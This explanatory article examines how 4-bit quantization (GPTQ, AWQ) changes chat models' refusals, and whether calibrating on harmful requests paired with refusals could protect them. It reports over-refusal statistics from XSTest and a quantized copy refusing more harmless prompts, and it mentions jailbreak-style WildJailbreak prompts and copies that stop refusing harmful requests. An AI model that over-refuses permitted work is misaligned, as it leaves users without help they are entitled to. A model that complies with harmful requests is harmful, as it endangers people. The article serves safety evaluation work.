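# Harmful requests and refusals as calibration data for quantizing language models

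## Calibration sets, refusals and the idea of combining them

Post-training quantization shrinks a trained language model by storing its weights, the numbers set during training, in fewer bits, without retraining the model. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), which introduced one of the standard 4-bit methods, puts the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 at 326 gigabytes in a 16-bit format; at 4 bits they would take a little over a quarter of that. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), most chat models that run on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it is still capable, but assumes without testing that it refuses the same requests as the original.

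Many quantizers, including GPTQ and AWQ, run a small body of sample text, called the calibration set, through the model to limit the damage from rounding. This text usually comes from the web or from collections of chat conversations. One proposal for protecting refusals is to add refusal pairs to the set, each consisting of a harmful request and a reply that declines it, so that they influence how the quantizer rounds.

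### Rounding one weight to 4 bits

Four bits can encode sixteen values. A quantizer divides each weight matrix into small groups, commonly of 32, 64 or 128 weights, and gives every group its own ladder of sixteen evenly spaced values. Two numbers fix the ladder. The scale, s, is the distance between neighbouring values, and the zero-point, z, is the position on the ladder that stands for zero. The quantizer stores a weight w as a whole number q, and the computer turns q back into an approximate weight ŵ when the model runs:

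q = round(w / s) + z

ŵ = s × (q − z)

If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, sixteen values have fifteen gaps between them, so s = 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 and z = 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. Dividing a weight of 0.137 by the scale gives 2.74, which rounds to 3, so q = 3 + 6 = 9 and ŵ = 0.05 × (9 − 6) = 0.15. The error is +0.013. If the quantizer always picks the nearest value, no weight in this group moves by more than half a step, 0.025.

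Some quantizers leave out the zero-point. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) analyse a symmetric version whose scale is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 8. In this example, the scale is 0.45 / 8 = 0.056, so the same weight becomes 0.1125, with an error of −0.0245. Two 4-bit formats can therefore shift the same weight in opposite directions. According to *AutoAWQ Quantized Inference*, a guide from the compression toolkit LLMC, the AutoAWQ library produces files that use a zero-point.

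The scales and offsets also take up space. With these included, Kaya's 4-bit builds use 4.5 bits per weight for groups of 64 and 5 bits per weight for groups of 32.

### Why quantizers run text through the model

Rounding every weight to its nearest value needs no text, but methods that use a calibration set typically recover more accuracy, especially at low bit widths, according to vLLM's *Choosing your dataset*, a guide from the open-source project that maintains the llm-compressor library. Calibration helps because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, so the error that rounding causes in the sum depends on the inputs.

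An example with two weights shows this. The first is the weight of 0.137, now stored as 0.15. The second, from the same group, is 0.22, which the quantizer could round to 0.20, the nearest value, or to 0.25. The errors in the layer's output for two pairs of inputs are as follows.

| Second weight stored as | Output error on inputs (1, 1) | Output error on inputs (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (nearest) | −0.007 | +0.033 |
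| 0.25 | +0.043 | −0.017 |

The nearest value is better when the text the model will process mostly produces inputs like (1, 1), but the farther value is better when that text mostly produces inputs like (1, −1), even though choosing it changes the weight more.

Calibration text supplies these inputs. The quantizer runs the text through the original model and records what enters each layer (the activations). Frantar and colleagues state the goal for a single layer as finding rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

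‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W holds the original weights and X the recorded inputs, one column for each token (a word or piece of a word). This quantity is the reconstruction error. GPTQ reduces it by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded, and AWQ by rescaling some columns of weights before it rounds them. Neither method uses labels. A refusal in the calibration set therefore does not teach the model to refuse, as an example in training would. It only adds columns to X.

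### The usual set and the present defaults

The conventional calibration set has 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in total. Williams and Aletras (2023) trace this convention through the main methods in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They report that researchers draw the sequences at random, usually from web text such as C4, a filtered crawl of English pages. These researchers assume the methods are robust to the choice of text and expect little benefit from adding more.

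That assumption holds up fairly well for the accuracy of 4-bit models on ordinary tasks. Williams and Aletras quantized LLaMA-7B with GPTQ, using ten calibration sets from each of five text sources. Mean accuracy on a set of mostly commonsense tasks stayed between 63.1% and 63.3%, compared with 64.3% for the original model. A follow-up paper, *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024), also tested calibration on tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. With GPTQ, Mistral 7B scored 66.0% after calibration on random tokens and 66.8% after calibration on C4. With AWQ, it scored 66.5% and 67.1%. None of these tasks tests refusal, so the results cannot show that the choice of text has as little effect on refusals.

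Current tools follow the convention only loosely. Most let the user choose the text, so their worked examples serve as defaults in practice. vLLM's *oneshot* gives the settings for llm-compressor, and vLLM's *GPTQModel* gives those for GPTQModel, a GPTQ library. AutoAWQ was the standard library for AWQ, but vLLM's *AutoAWQ* now marks it as deprecated, and llm-compressor has taken over its function. The manual for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, describes a separate tool that computes an importance matrix, a record of which inputs to each layer are large.

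| Tool | Calibration text | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| llm-compressor | No default; the GPTQ example uses UltraChat, a set of chat conversations | 512 samples by default; up to 2,048 tokens each in the example |
| GPTQModel | The user supplies it; the example uses C4 | 1,024 texts in the example |
| AutoAWQ (deprecated) | The example names none | Library's own setting |
| llama.cpp | The user must supply a file; the manual's example is Wikipedia text | The whole file, unless the user sets a limit |

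AutoAWQ's default calibration text is poorly documented. In *Calibration Data*, a Hugging Face user, amirm, asked which text was used to calibrate one published model, and someone replied that they believed it was a validation extract of the Pile, a large public training corpus. This would fit the advice of Lin and colleagues, who took their calibration text from pre-training data to avoid overfitting to one task.

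Default settings also change between versions. A June 2026 copy of vLLM's *oneshot* truncated samples to 384 tokens by default, whereas the November 2026 version allows as many tokens as the model's tokenizer accepts. With the default of 512 samples, the June copy used at most 196,608 tokens for calibration, fewer than the conventional set contains.

Calibration sets also differ in chat formatting. A chat model's input follows a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Web text and Wikipedia articles have no such turns. Qwen, which develops a family of open models, tells users to calibrate GPTQ on their fine-tuning data after putting it into the template. The llama.cpp tool parses these markers as special tokens only if the user enables that option.

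For calibrating quantization, the vLLM guides suggest UltraChat, Open-Platypus (a set of instructions with answers), WikiText and C4, none of which is a safety dataset. But the guides also generally advise using calibration text that represents the intended use, and a public chat service has to expect some harmful requests.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A base model, trained on large amounts of text, only continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on example conversations, including harmful requests paired with refusals. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which people or another model score replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Refusing a harmful request scores well, but refusing a harmless one should score badly.

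The resulting behaviour is concentrated at the start of the reply. Kaya takes this finding from Qi and colleagues and illustrates it with his own experiment. He gave 562 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with about three billion weights, and began each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. An automated judge rated 18.0% of the unquantized model's replies as harmful. When the model began the reply itself, it almost never complied.

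Refusal also leaves a fairly simple trace inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a list of some thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging these points over many harmful requests and subtracting their average over many harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues, on whose 2024 work Kaya relies, found that this single direction largely governs refusal. *RISA* (2026), a study of refusal calibration, includes one baseline that removes the direction from the activations to suppress refusal and another that adds it to strengthen refusal. An activation's projection is how far it lies along the direction. Kaya found that projections shifted even in quantized copies whose behaviour had not changed, so the direction is a poor predictor of which copy will refuse less.

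### Three measures

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a reference text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading those before it. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Lin and colleagues give a sense of the range. On WikiText the model OPT-6.7B scores 10.86 at 16 bits, 23.54 after plain rounding to 3 bits, and 11.39 after 3-bit AWQ.

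Attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model complies with. Another model usually classifies each reply as compliant or not. *RISA* separately reports the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal.

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Chat models vary widely in how often they do this, even before quantization. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the unquantized models declined between 2.0% and 45.6% of these prompts, with an average of 18.6%.

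All three numbers are needed to show that a method preserves refusals. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Good perplexity is also weak evidence, because perplexity is averaged over every token of a text that contains almost no refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes perplexity and safety as decoupled in models with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits.

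### The proposal

The usual calibration set is random web text, which contains few harmful requests and almost no examples of an assistant politely refusing a request. The activations that occur as a chat model begins to refuse are therefore rare or absent in X, and the quantizer fits its corrections to other activations. Errors that matter for refusal may then go uncorrected, or grow while the quantizer reduces errors elsewhere. Refusal pairs would put the missing activations into X, so the quantizer would fit its corrections to them too.

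How much they count depends on their token share, written λ: the fraction of all calibration tokens that come from refusal pairs. If E_generic and E_refusal are the average reconstruction errors per token on the two kinds of text, the quantizer minimises

(1 − λ) × E_generic + λ × E_refusal

Refusals are short, so λ grows slowly as refusal pairs are added. If 128 refusal pairs of 100 tokens each replace part of a conventional set, they fill 12,800 of its 262,144 tokens, and λ is 4.9%. If only the first five tokens of each reply matter for refusal, those tokens make up 0.24% of the set.

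Whether such a small share of refusals can change the rounding depends on the activations. In the two-weight example, suppose inputs like (1, 1) represent generic text and inputs like (1, −1) represent refusals. If the quantizer minimizes squared error with weight λ on the refusals, it switches the second weight from 0.20 to 0.25 only when λ exceeds 69%. If the refusal inputs are five times as large, (5, −5), the threshold falls to about 8%, because squared error grows with the square of the input. A small share of refusal pairs can therefore change the rounding if refusal activations are large, or if two rounding choices give nearly the same error on generic text. Real layers have thousands of inputs, and such near-ties are plausible in directions that generic text seldom uses.

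The effect of calibrating on refusals also depends on the quantizer. Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ may overfit its calibration set, and if it can overfit web text, it could also fit refusals closely. They say AWQ relies on the set only minimally, because it measures just the average size of each input channel. This protects AWQ against a badly chosen set, but it also limits how much refusal pairs can influence the result.

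Few studies have tested the proposal directly. A closely related method, *Q-realign* (2026), calibrates on 150 harmful and 50 benign samples, but unlike GPTQ and AWQ, it learns its quantization settings by training on those samples.

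## How quantization changes refusal, and how small changes are measured

Adding refusal pairs to a calibration set makes sense only if quantization damages refusals, and audits have produced different results on whether it does. In some, quantized copies refused far fewer harmful requests than the original model. In others, refusals changed little, and a few copies refused more. The results differ partly because each quantizer rounds the weights in its own way. Measurement also explains some of the difference, because a quantized copy changes its answers to many individual prompts even when its overall refusal rate stays the same.

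### What the audits found

Auditors take their harmful requests from public test sets such as AdvBench, XSafety and SORRY-Bench. WildJailbreak contains requests phrased to get past a model's refusals, along with harmless requests phrased in the same style.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared AWQ with three other quantizers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They selected 1,067 questions from XSafety that a model was likely to decline, and a judge model rated whether each reply was safe, which is a broader measure than the refusal rate. At 16 bits, 93.1% of Llama's replies were safe, compared with 89.5% at 4 bits with AWQ, 93.3% with QUIK and 84.4% with QUIP#. AWQ did better than QUIK on Mistral, where 83.1% of replies were safe with AWQ, 76.4% with QUIK and 84.8% with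 the original model.

Five linguists also rated the Llama replies by hand. They judged 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the 4-bit QUIK copy and 13.5% for a 2-bit QUIP# copy. The 2-bit copy also produced gibberish or repeated text in 6.3% of its replies, so quantization had damaged more than its ability to refuse. These results come from the first version of the paper, which covers 24 settings and does not include GPTQ. Kaya describes the audit as covering 66 quantized variants and reports the same conclusion, that no method was consistently the safest.

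*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest drops in refusal rate. It audits 51 combinations of model and format, built from six models with at most about seven billion weights. Eleven of the 51 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ copies. In seven of these, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while reply quality held steady or improved, as measured by BERTScore, which estimates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text.

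| Model | Format | Change in refusal rate (points) | Change in BERTScore (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | −61.8 | +8.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | −55.5 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −22.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −15.9 | −1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −12.3 | −0.3 |

Llama.cpp's usual 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, according to a judge model, whereas the largest changes under AWQ and GPTQ were 56.8 and 51.4 points. A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same label as the first on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and all the combinations classed as dangerous using the first judge's labels were still classed as dangerous using the second's.

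The top rows of the table may reflect general damage from a failed quantization. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, a project report with the same data counts as Kadadekar's paper, attributes the quality gains of the small Llama copies to degenerate output that happens to score well. A copy that no longer writes normal replies may also stop refusing because its output is degenerate. Kaya saw a quantization fail too, and had to discard a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because the probability it gave to ordinary text had collapsed. The drops of 12 to 23 points in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, where quality barely moved, are better evidence of a loss specific to refusal. Their baselines differ, though, because Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* compares models below seven billion weights with a 16-bit original but seven-billion-weight models with an 8-bit copy.

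Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a much milder effect. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, and had a panel of six models judge about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the nine to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The study tested GPTQ only at 8 bits, so it gives no evidence on the 4-bit GPTQ copies that did so badly in Kadadekar's audit.

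None of these studies isolates the effect of calibration text. Kharinaev and colleagues do not name a calibration set where they describe their quantization procedures. Kadadekar made the copies with the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ libraries and does not state what calibration text the libraries used. The abstract of Prasad and Pal's paper mentions none. Kaya calibrated his AWQ and GPTQ copies on 128 sequences of 512 tokens from the default text of mlx-lm, a toolkit for running models on Apple computers. That is 65,536 tokens, a quarter of the conventional set.

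Kaya and Kadadekar both tested GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B and got opposite results. Kadadekar's copy refused 20.9 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with 5.2 points fewer harmful requests. The copies were made with different software and tested on different prompts, and the calibration text may also have differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. A result for one GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B may therefore not hold for another.

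### Comparing a copy with its original, prompt by prompt

Kaya's November 2026 study tests how 4-bit rounding changes refusal in three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Every copy of a model receives the same prompts as the original, and a judge model labels each reply by whether it did what the prompt asked. For each comparison, Kaya reports the shift, which is the difference between the two compliance rates, and the churn, which is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction. All models decode greedily, always picking the most probable next token, so the same weights produce the same reply every time.

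In the forced-start setting, the model receives the 562 harmful requests described earlier and must continue a reply whose first eight tokens already comply. In the free-start setting, it receives 400 WildJailbreak prompts and writes the whole reply itself.

Before testing 4-bit copies, Kaya ran 8-bit ones as a control. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights so little that the probability of ordinary text stayed almost exactly the same. But only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' forced-start replies matched the original's word for word, and the label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The compliance rates moved by about one point at most, which is within sampling error. Kaya attributes the label changes to many of these replies being close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny disturbance changes an early token, the rest of the reply follows from it, and the label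 can flip either way. A list of prompts on which a quantized copy newly complies is therefore poor evidence of damage, because a harmless change to the weights also produces such a list.

At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. The 4-bit copies use mlx-lm's default format, which rounds weights in groups of 64, each to its nearest value, and needs no calibration text. The table shows their differences from the originals in percentage points.

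| Model | Harmful replies, forced start | Compliance, free start | Refusal of safe XSTest prompts | Refusal of harmless WildJailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Two changes on harmful prompts were statistically significant in the main tests. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often, rising from 18.0% to 24.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer free-start prompts, falling from 45.0% to 34.8%. The quantized Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had become more cautious about that style without getting better at recognising harm.

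The size of these numbers depends on the judge. Kaya labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without seeing which copy had written them, and his labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at +19.4 points, with a wide interval from +6.0 to +33.4. Most of the gap between his result and the judge's comes from replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply. He counted these as harmful, while the judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. In both sets of labels, Qwen2.5-3B shifted towards harm and the other two models showed no significant forced-start shift. Kaya, the study's author, was the only human labeller, so his labels are a useful but not independent check on the judge.

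Lost capability does not explain which models shift. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest free-start shift, although 4-bit rounding raised its perplexity the least of the three, by about 4%. (Kaya measures the average log-probability that a quantized copy gives to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. A fall of 0.038 per token multiplies perplexity by e^0.038, or 1.039.) Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity rose by about 15%. A different 4-bit format, MXFP4, raised Qwen's perplexity by about 30% but left its forced-start behaviour unchanged.

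### Shuffled, mirrored and scaled rounding errors

A 4-bit copy is the original model plus a particular pattern of small errors. Refusal might be so sensitive that any errors of that size shift it in the same direction for a given model. Better calibration text would then help little, because errors of roughly that size remain whichever text is used. But if the pattern matters, a quantizer that produced a different one could avoid the shift.

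Kaya separated these possibilities by building models with artificial errors. Let E be the rounding error, the 4-bit weights minus the original weights W. Each artificial model changes W by a variation on E:

- the mirrored error, W − E, which moves every weight the same distance the other way
- three shuffled errors, which move the values of E around within each group of 64 weights
- three random errors, which replace E with noise of the same overall size
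- scaled errors, W + ½E and W + 2E

He stored all of them at 16 bits, so they differ from the original only in the error he added. To check the method, he also built W + E, which should behave like the real 4-bit copy. It did, with shifts of +4.8 and −10.7 points in the two cases where a shift had appeared.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
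|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled and random, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Shuffled and random, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Other errors of the same size have an average effect near zero, and reversing the real error reverses the sign of the estimate. The shift also grows almost in proportion to the size of the error. Kaya concludes that both shifts come from the specific pattern of rounding.

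That conclusion is firmer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled copies shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, averaging almost half the real shift, while its three random copies shifted slightly the other way. If only the sign of the error mattered, Llama's real and mirrored shifts would cancel exactly, but they average −3.3 points. Up to a third of Llama's shift may therefore be a general tendency to become more cautious when its weights are disturbed. Six artificial errors per model are also few for estimating how widely such disturbances vary.

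The half-size error matters most for anyone who screens quantized models by perplexity. On Llama-3.2-3B it raised perplexity by about 0.5%, which most checks would ignore, but compliance fell by 5.8 percentage points. Larger losses can also go unnoticed. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized the intermediate results that a model stores while it generates text, but not the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by a factor of 1.03. These results fit the decoupling of perplexity from safety that *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* describes.

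If the pattern of rounding determines the shift in refusal, then calibration can change refusal, because it changes that pattern. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ copies use the same weight format and number of bits as the default copy and differ only in the stored values. AWQ kept Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but removed Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0, with an interval from −3.0 to +4.8). GPTQ left Llama with a shift of −5.2, about half the default's. GPTQ's error on Llama was about 20% larger than that of plain rounding and only weakly resembled it (a cosine of 0.32, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated). So a quantizer can change the weights more than plain rounding does and still change refusal less.

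However, Kaya compared quantizers, and each calibrated one used a single general-purpose text. His results show that the choice of rounded values can alter refusal, but not that calibrating on refusal pairs would lead a quantizer to choose better values.

### Why the refusal direction survives

Refusal may depend largely on one direction in a model's activations, but quantization can remove refusals while hardly changing that direction. Kadadekar computed the refusal direction separately in each AWQ and GPTQ copy and compared it with the direction in the 16-bit model. The cosine between them was always above 0.97, an angle of at most 14 degrees, even in copies that had lost more than half their refusals. Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili for a similar result, with cosines above 0.99 under 8-bit and AWQ quantization.

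Part of the reason is that the direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppose quantization adds the same displacement δ to both averages:

(μ_harmful + δ) − (μ_harmless + δ) = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

If quantization shifts the activations for every request by the same δ, the shift cancels when the refusal direction is computed, so the direction stays the same. But if δ points away from refusal, some harmful requests that the model used to refuse will fall below the level that triggers a refusal.

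In a made-up example, harmful requests have an average projection of 8 on the refusal direction and harmless ones 0. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 5. It then complies with 6.7% of harmful requests. If quantization lowers every projection by 0.8 without changing the direction, the model complies with 13.6%, about twice as many, and also refuses fewer harmless requests.

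Kaya measured such displacements. Under a forced start, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's projection at the start of the reply was 0.80 lower than the original's, as the example would suggest, and the mirrored error raised the projection by 0.13. But the displacement did not predict behaviour well. One of the random errors lowered Qwen's projection by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. Under a free start, the 4-bit copy's projection fell even further, by 1.42, but its compliance did not change. Across 15 versions of Qwen, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44, which was not statistically significant. For Llama it was −0.54 across 14 versions, but the double-size error, which had the largest effect on behaviour, moved the projection in the wrong direction.

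So something besides the position along this direction must matter. Quantization also rounds the weights of the layers after the point of measurement, which turn the activation into words. The size of the quantization error in individual neurons does not explain which copies lose their refusals either. Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests, and found that they had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest. This was equally true of copies that kept their refusals and copies that lost them.

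A well-preserved direction, or even a well-preserved projection, is therefore no proof that a copy calibrated on refusal pairs still refuses.

### Why labels change

The boundary effect that Kaya proposes has support from models that do simpler jobs. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score replies during training, and counted how often quantization reversed their preference between two replies. Its model of these reversals treats quantization as random noise in the margin, the difference between the two scores:

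probability of a flip = Φ(−m / σ)

where m is the size of the original margin, σ is the typical size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference with no margin flips half the time, one with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ about 2%. Between 89% and 100% of actual flips fell on comparisons whose margin was below 2σ. The formula did less well for chat models acting as judges. It predicted that 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's decisions would flip under one 4-bit format, and 37.6% did.

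Many individual decisions can flip with little change overall. In the same study, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B judge changed 6.37% of its decisions, 94 in one direction and 96 in the other, and its accuracy moved by 0.07 points. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar concentration of flips among low-confidence answers in models that answer decision questions. In one model, 90% of the flips under Q4_K_M came from the 16.3% of questions on which the original model was less than 70% confident. Neither study tests refusals, but a refusal is also a decision with a margin, and the forced start makes that margin small for many replies.

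Random sampling adds more noise, because chat services usually sample each token from the model's probabilities, and the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. When Kaya sampled from the unquantized models, two runs of the same weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). Between 18% and 28% of prompts received a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. Prasad and Pal found that temperature was a bigger risk than quantization. At the highest temperature, their measure of decision instability reached 53.0%, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

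Automatic labels can also show changes that did not happen. In Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143*, a person checked flips that keyword matching had detected, and only about 27 in 100 were real changes between refusing and complying. The others were refusals in new wording, such as a reply that opened with a factual remark before declining. Quantized models are particularly prone to this error. Kadadekar found that quantized copies with damaged refusals also begin their refusals in more varied ways, so a keyword list based on the original model's usual phrases will overstate the damage.

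### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose someone quantizes a model twice, with ordinary web text and with the same text plus refusal pairs, and runs both copies on the same n harmful prompts. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the web-text copy complies and c the number on which only the other copy complies. Prompts that both copies refuse, or both answer, say nothing about the difference. The estimated benefit is s = (b − c) / n, churn is d = (b + c) / n, and the 95% interval around s is approximately

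± 1.96 × √((d − s²) / n)

The s² term hardly matters when s is small. With 18% churn and 400 prompts, the interval is ±1.96 × √(0.18 / 400), or ±4.2 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes 1.96² × 0.18 / 0.02², or about 1,730 prompts. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

| Churn between the copies | Interval with 400 prompts | Prompts for ±2 points | Prompts for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
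| 5% | ±2.2 points | 480 | 1,920 |
| 10% | ±3.1 points | 960 | 3,840 |
| 18% | ±4.2 points | 1,730 | 6,910 |

The formula reproduces Kaya's published intervals closely. On Llama-3.2-3B's 400 free-start prompts, 54 changed from compliance to refusal and 13 the other way, which gives −10.3 ± 3.9 points. Kaya's own interval, from resampling the prompts, is −14.0 to −6.2. Testing both copies on the same prompts made the interval much narrower. With a separate set of 400 for each copy, it would have been ±6.8, and matching ±3.9 would have taken about three times as many prompts.

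With an interval of ±2 points, a true benefit of exactly 2 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Raising that chance to four in five takes about 3,500 prompts at 18% churn. By the judge's labels, the damage to Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points, so refusal pairs that repaired half of it would recover only 3.1 points. Detecting that with the same four-in-five chance would take about 1,470 prompts, while Kaya's forced-start set has 562. Over-refusal is even harder to measure because XSTest has only 250 safe prompts. With the 15% churn that Kaya saw on them for Qwen2.5-3B, the interval is ±4.8 points.

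Churn between two calibrated copies might be lower than 18%, because the same quantizer made both and most of the calibration text could be the same. Churn has to be measured for each pair. Rewording existing requests is an easy way to reach the necessary number of prompts, but versions of one question tend to get the same answer, so they do not count as independent. For SORRY-Bench, which contains such rewordings, Kaya calculated his intervals over its 120 underlying questions.

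Refusals also vary from one quantized copy to another, and testing more prompts does not reduce that variation. Each calibration set produces its own pattern of rounding, which can help or hurt refusals by chance. Kaya's shuffled and random errors give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Across the six versions of each model, the shifts had a standard deviation of 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 5.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B. For Qwen this is hardly more than the noise from a limited number of prompts, but for Llama it is well over twice that noise. Copies made with two web-text calibration sets would probably differ less than these artificial ones, but with only one copy per recipe, it is still impossible to separate the effect of the refusal pairs from chance.

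The remedy is to make several copies with each recipe, sampling new calibration text for each copy. Williams and Aletras did this with ten sets per source when they studied accuracy. If copies varied by 5 points, as Llama's did, ten copies per recipe would estimate the difference between the two averages to within about ±4.7 points. If they varied by 2 points, the margin would be about ±1.9 points.

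## How calibration text shapes the weights in GPTQ

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the errors so far. The calibration text affects these adjustments only through the layer's Hessian, a table that records how large the layer's inputs are and how they vary together. Calibrating on harmful requests paired with refusals can therefore change the quantized model only by changing the Hessians.

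### From text to the Hessian

GPTQ tries to minimise the reconstruction error of each layer, ‖WX − ŴX‖². Frantar and colleagues note that this total is a sum over the rows of W, because each row produces one of the layer's outputs. If Δ is the list of rounding errors in one row (stored weight minus original weight), the row contributes

Δ H Δᵀ, where H = XXᵀ

H has one row and one column for each input of the layer. The entry for inputs i and j is their product, summed over all calibration tokens. Each diagonal entry is the sum of squares of one input, which measures that input's size. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the two inputs tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. Frantar and colleagues define H with an extra factor of 2, but neither that factor nor dividing by the number of tokens changes any rounding decision, so H can be read as an average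 per token.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, GPTQ keeps only H from a calibration set of 262,144 tokens. H has about 8.4 million distinct entries, each an average over the tokens, and every row of the layer's weight matrix uses the same H. Word order, meaning and the boundary between request and reply matter only as far as they affect these averages.

Small inaccuracies in H can affect the finished model. Earlier versions of llm-compressor kept a running average of H, and the repeated multiplication and division built up numerical error. Red Hat (2026), a software company that works on the library, describes a fix that adds everything up and divides once at the end. This change alone improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 4%. Two GPTQ copies calibrated on the same text can therefore differ if they were made with different versions of the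 library.

### Rounding one column at a time

In the basic method, GPTQ sets the ladder of available values from the smallest and largest weights before it starts, so calibration text has no influence on the ladder. It then repeats these steps:

1. Round every weight in the next column to the nearest value on its row's ladder.
2. Calculate the error this leaves in each row.
3. Change the row's unrounded weights to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.

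*QuIP*, a paper on 2-bit quantization, gives a compact formula for the third step. *QuIP* (2023) calls GPTQ by its other name, OPTQ. Suppose the weights rounded so far have errors Δ_done. The best changes to the remaining weights are

Δ_rest = −Δ_done × H_done,rest × (H_rest,rest)⁻¹

H_done,rest is the part of the Hessian that links the inputs of rounded weights to those of unrounded ones, and H_rest,rest is the part that covers only the unrounded ones. After making these changes, GPTQ rounds the next column, which creates a new error, and repeats the calculation.

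A constructed example with two weights shows the effect. Both weights are 0.4 and the ladder has a step of 1, so each must become 0 or 1. Both inputs have a variance of 1 and an average of zero, and their correlation is c. GPTQ rounds the first weight down to 0, which leaves an error of −0.4. The formula then adds 0.4 × c to the second weight. If c is +0.5, the second weight becomes 0.6 and rounds up to 1, although by itself it would have rounded down. The two errors now partly cancel: when the first input is high, the output lacks some of its contribution, but the second input tends to be high too, and its weight is too large. The row's error is

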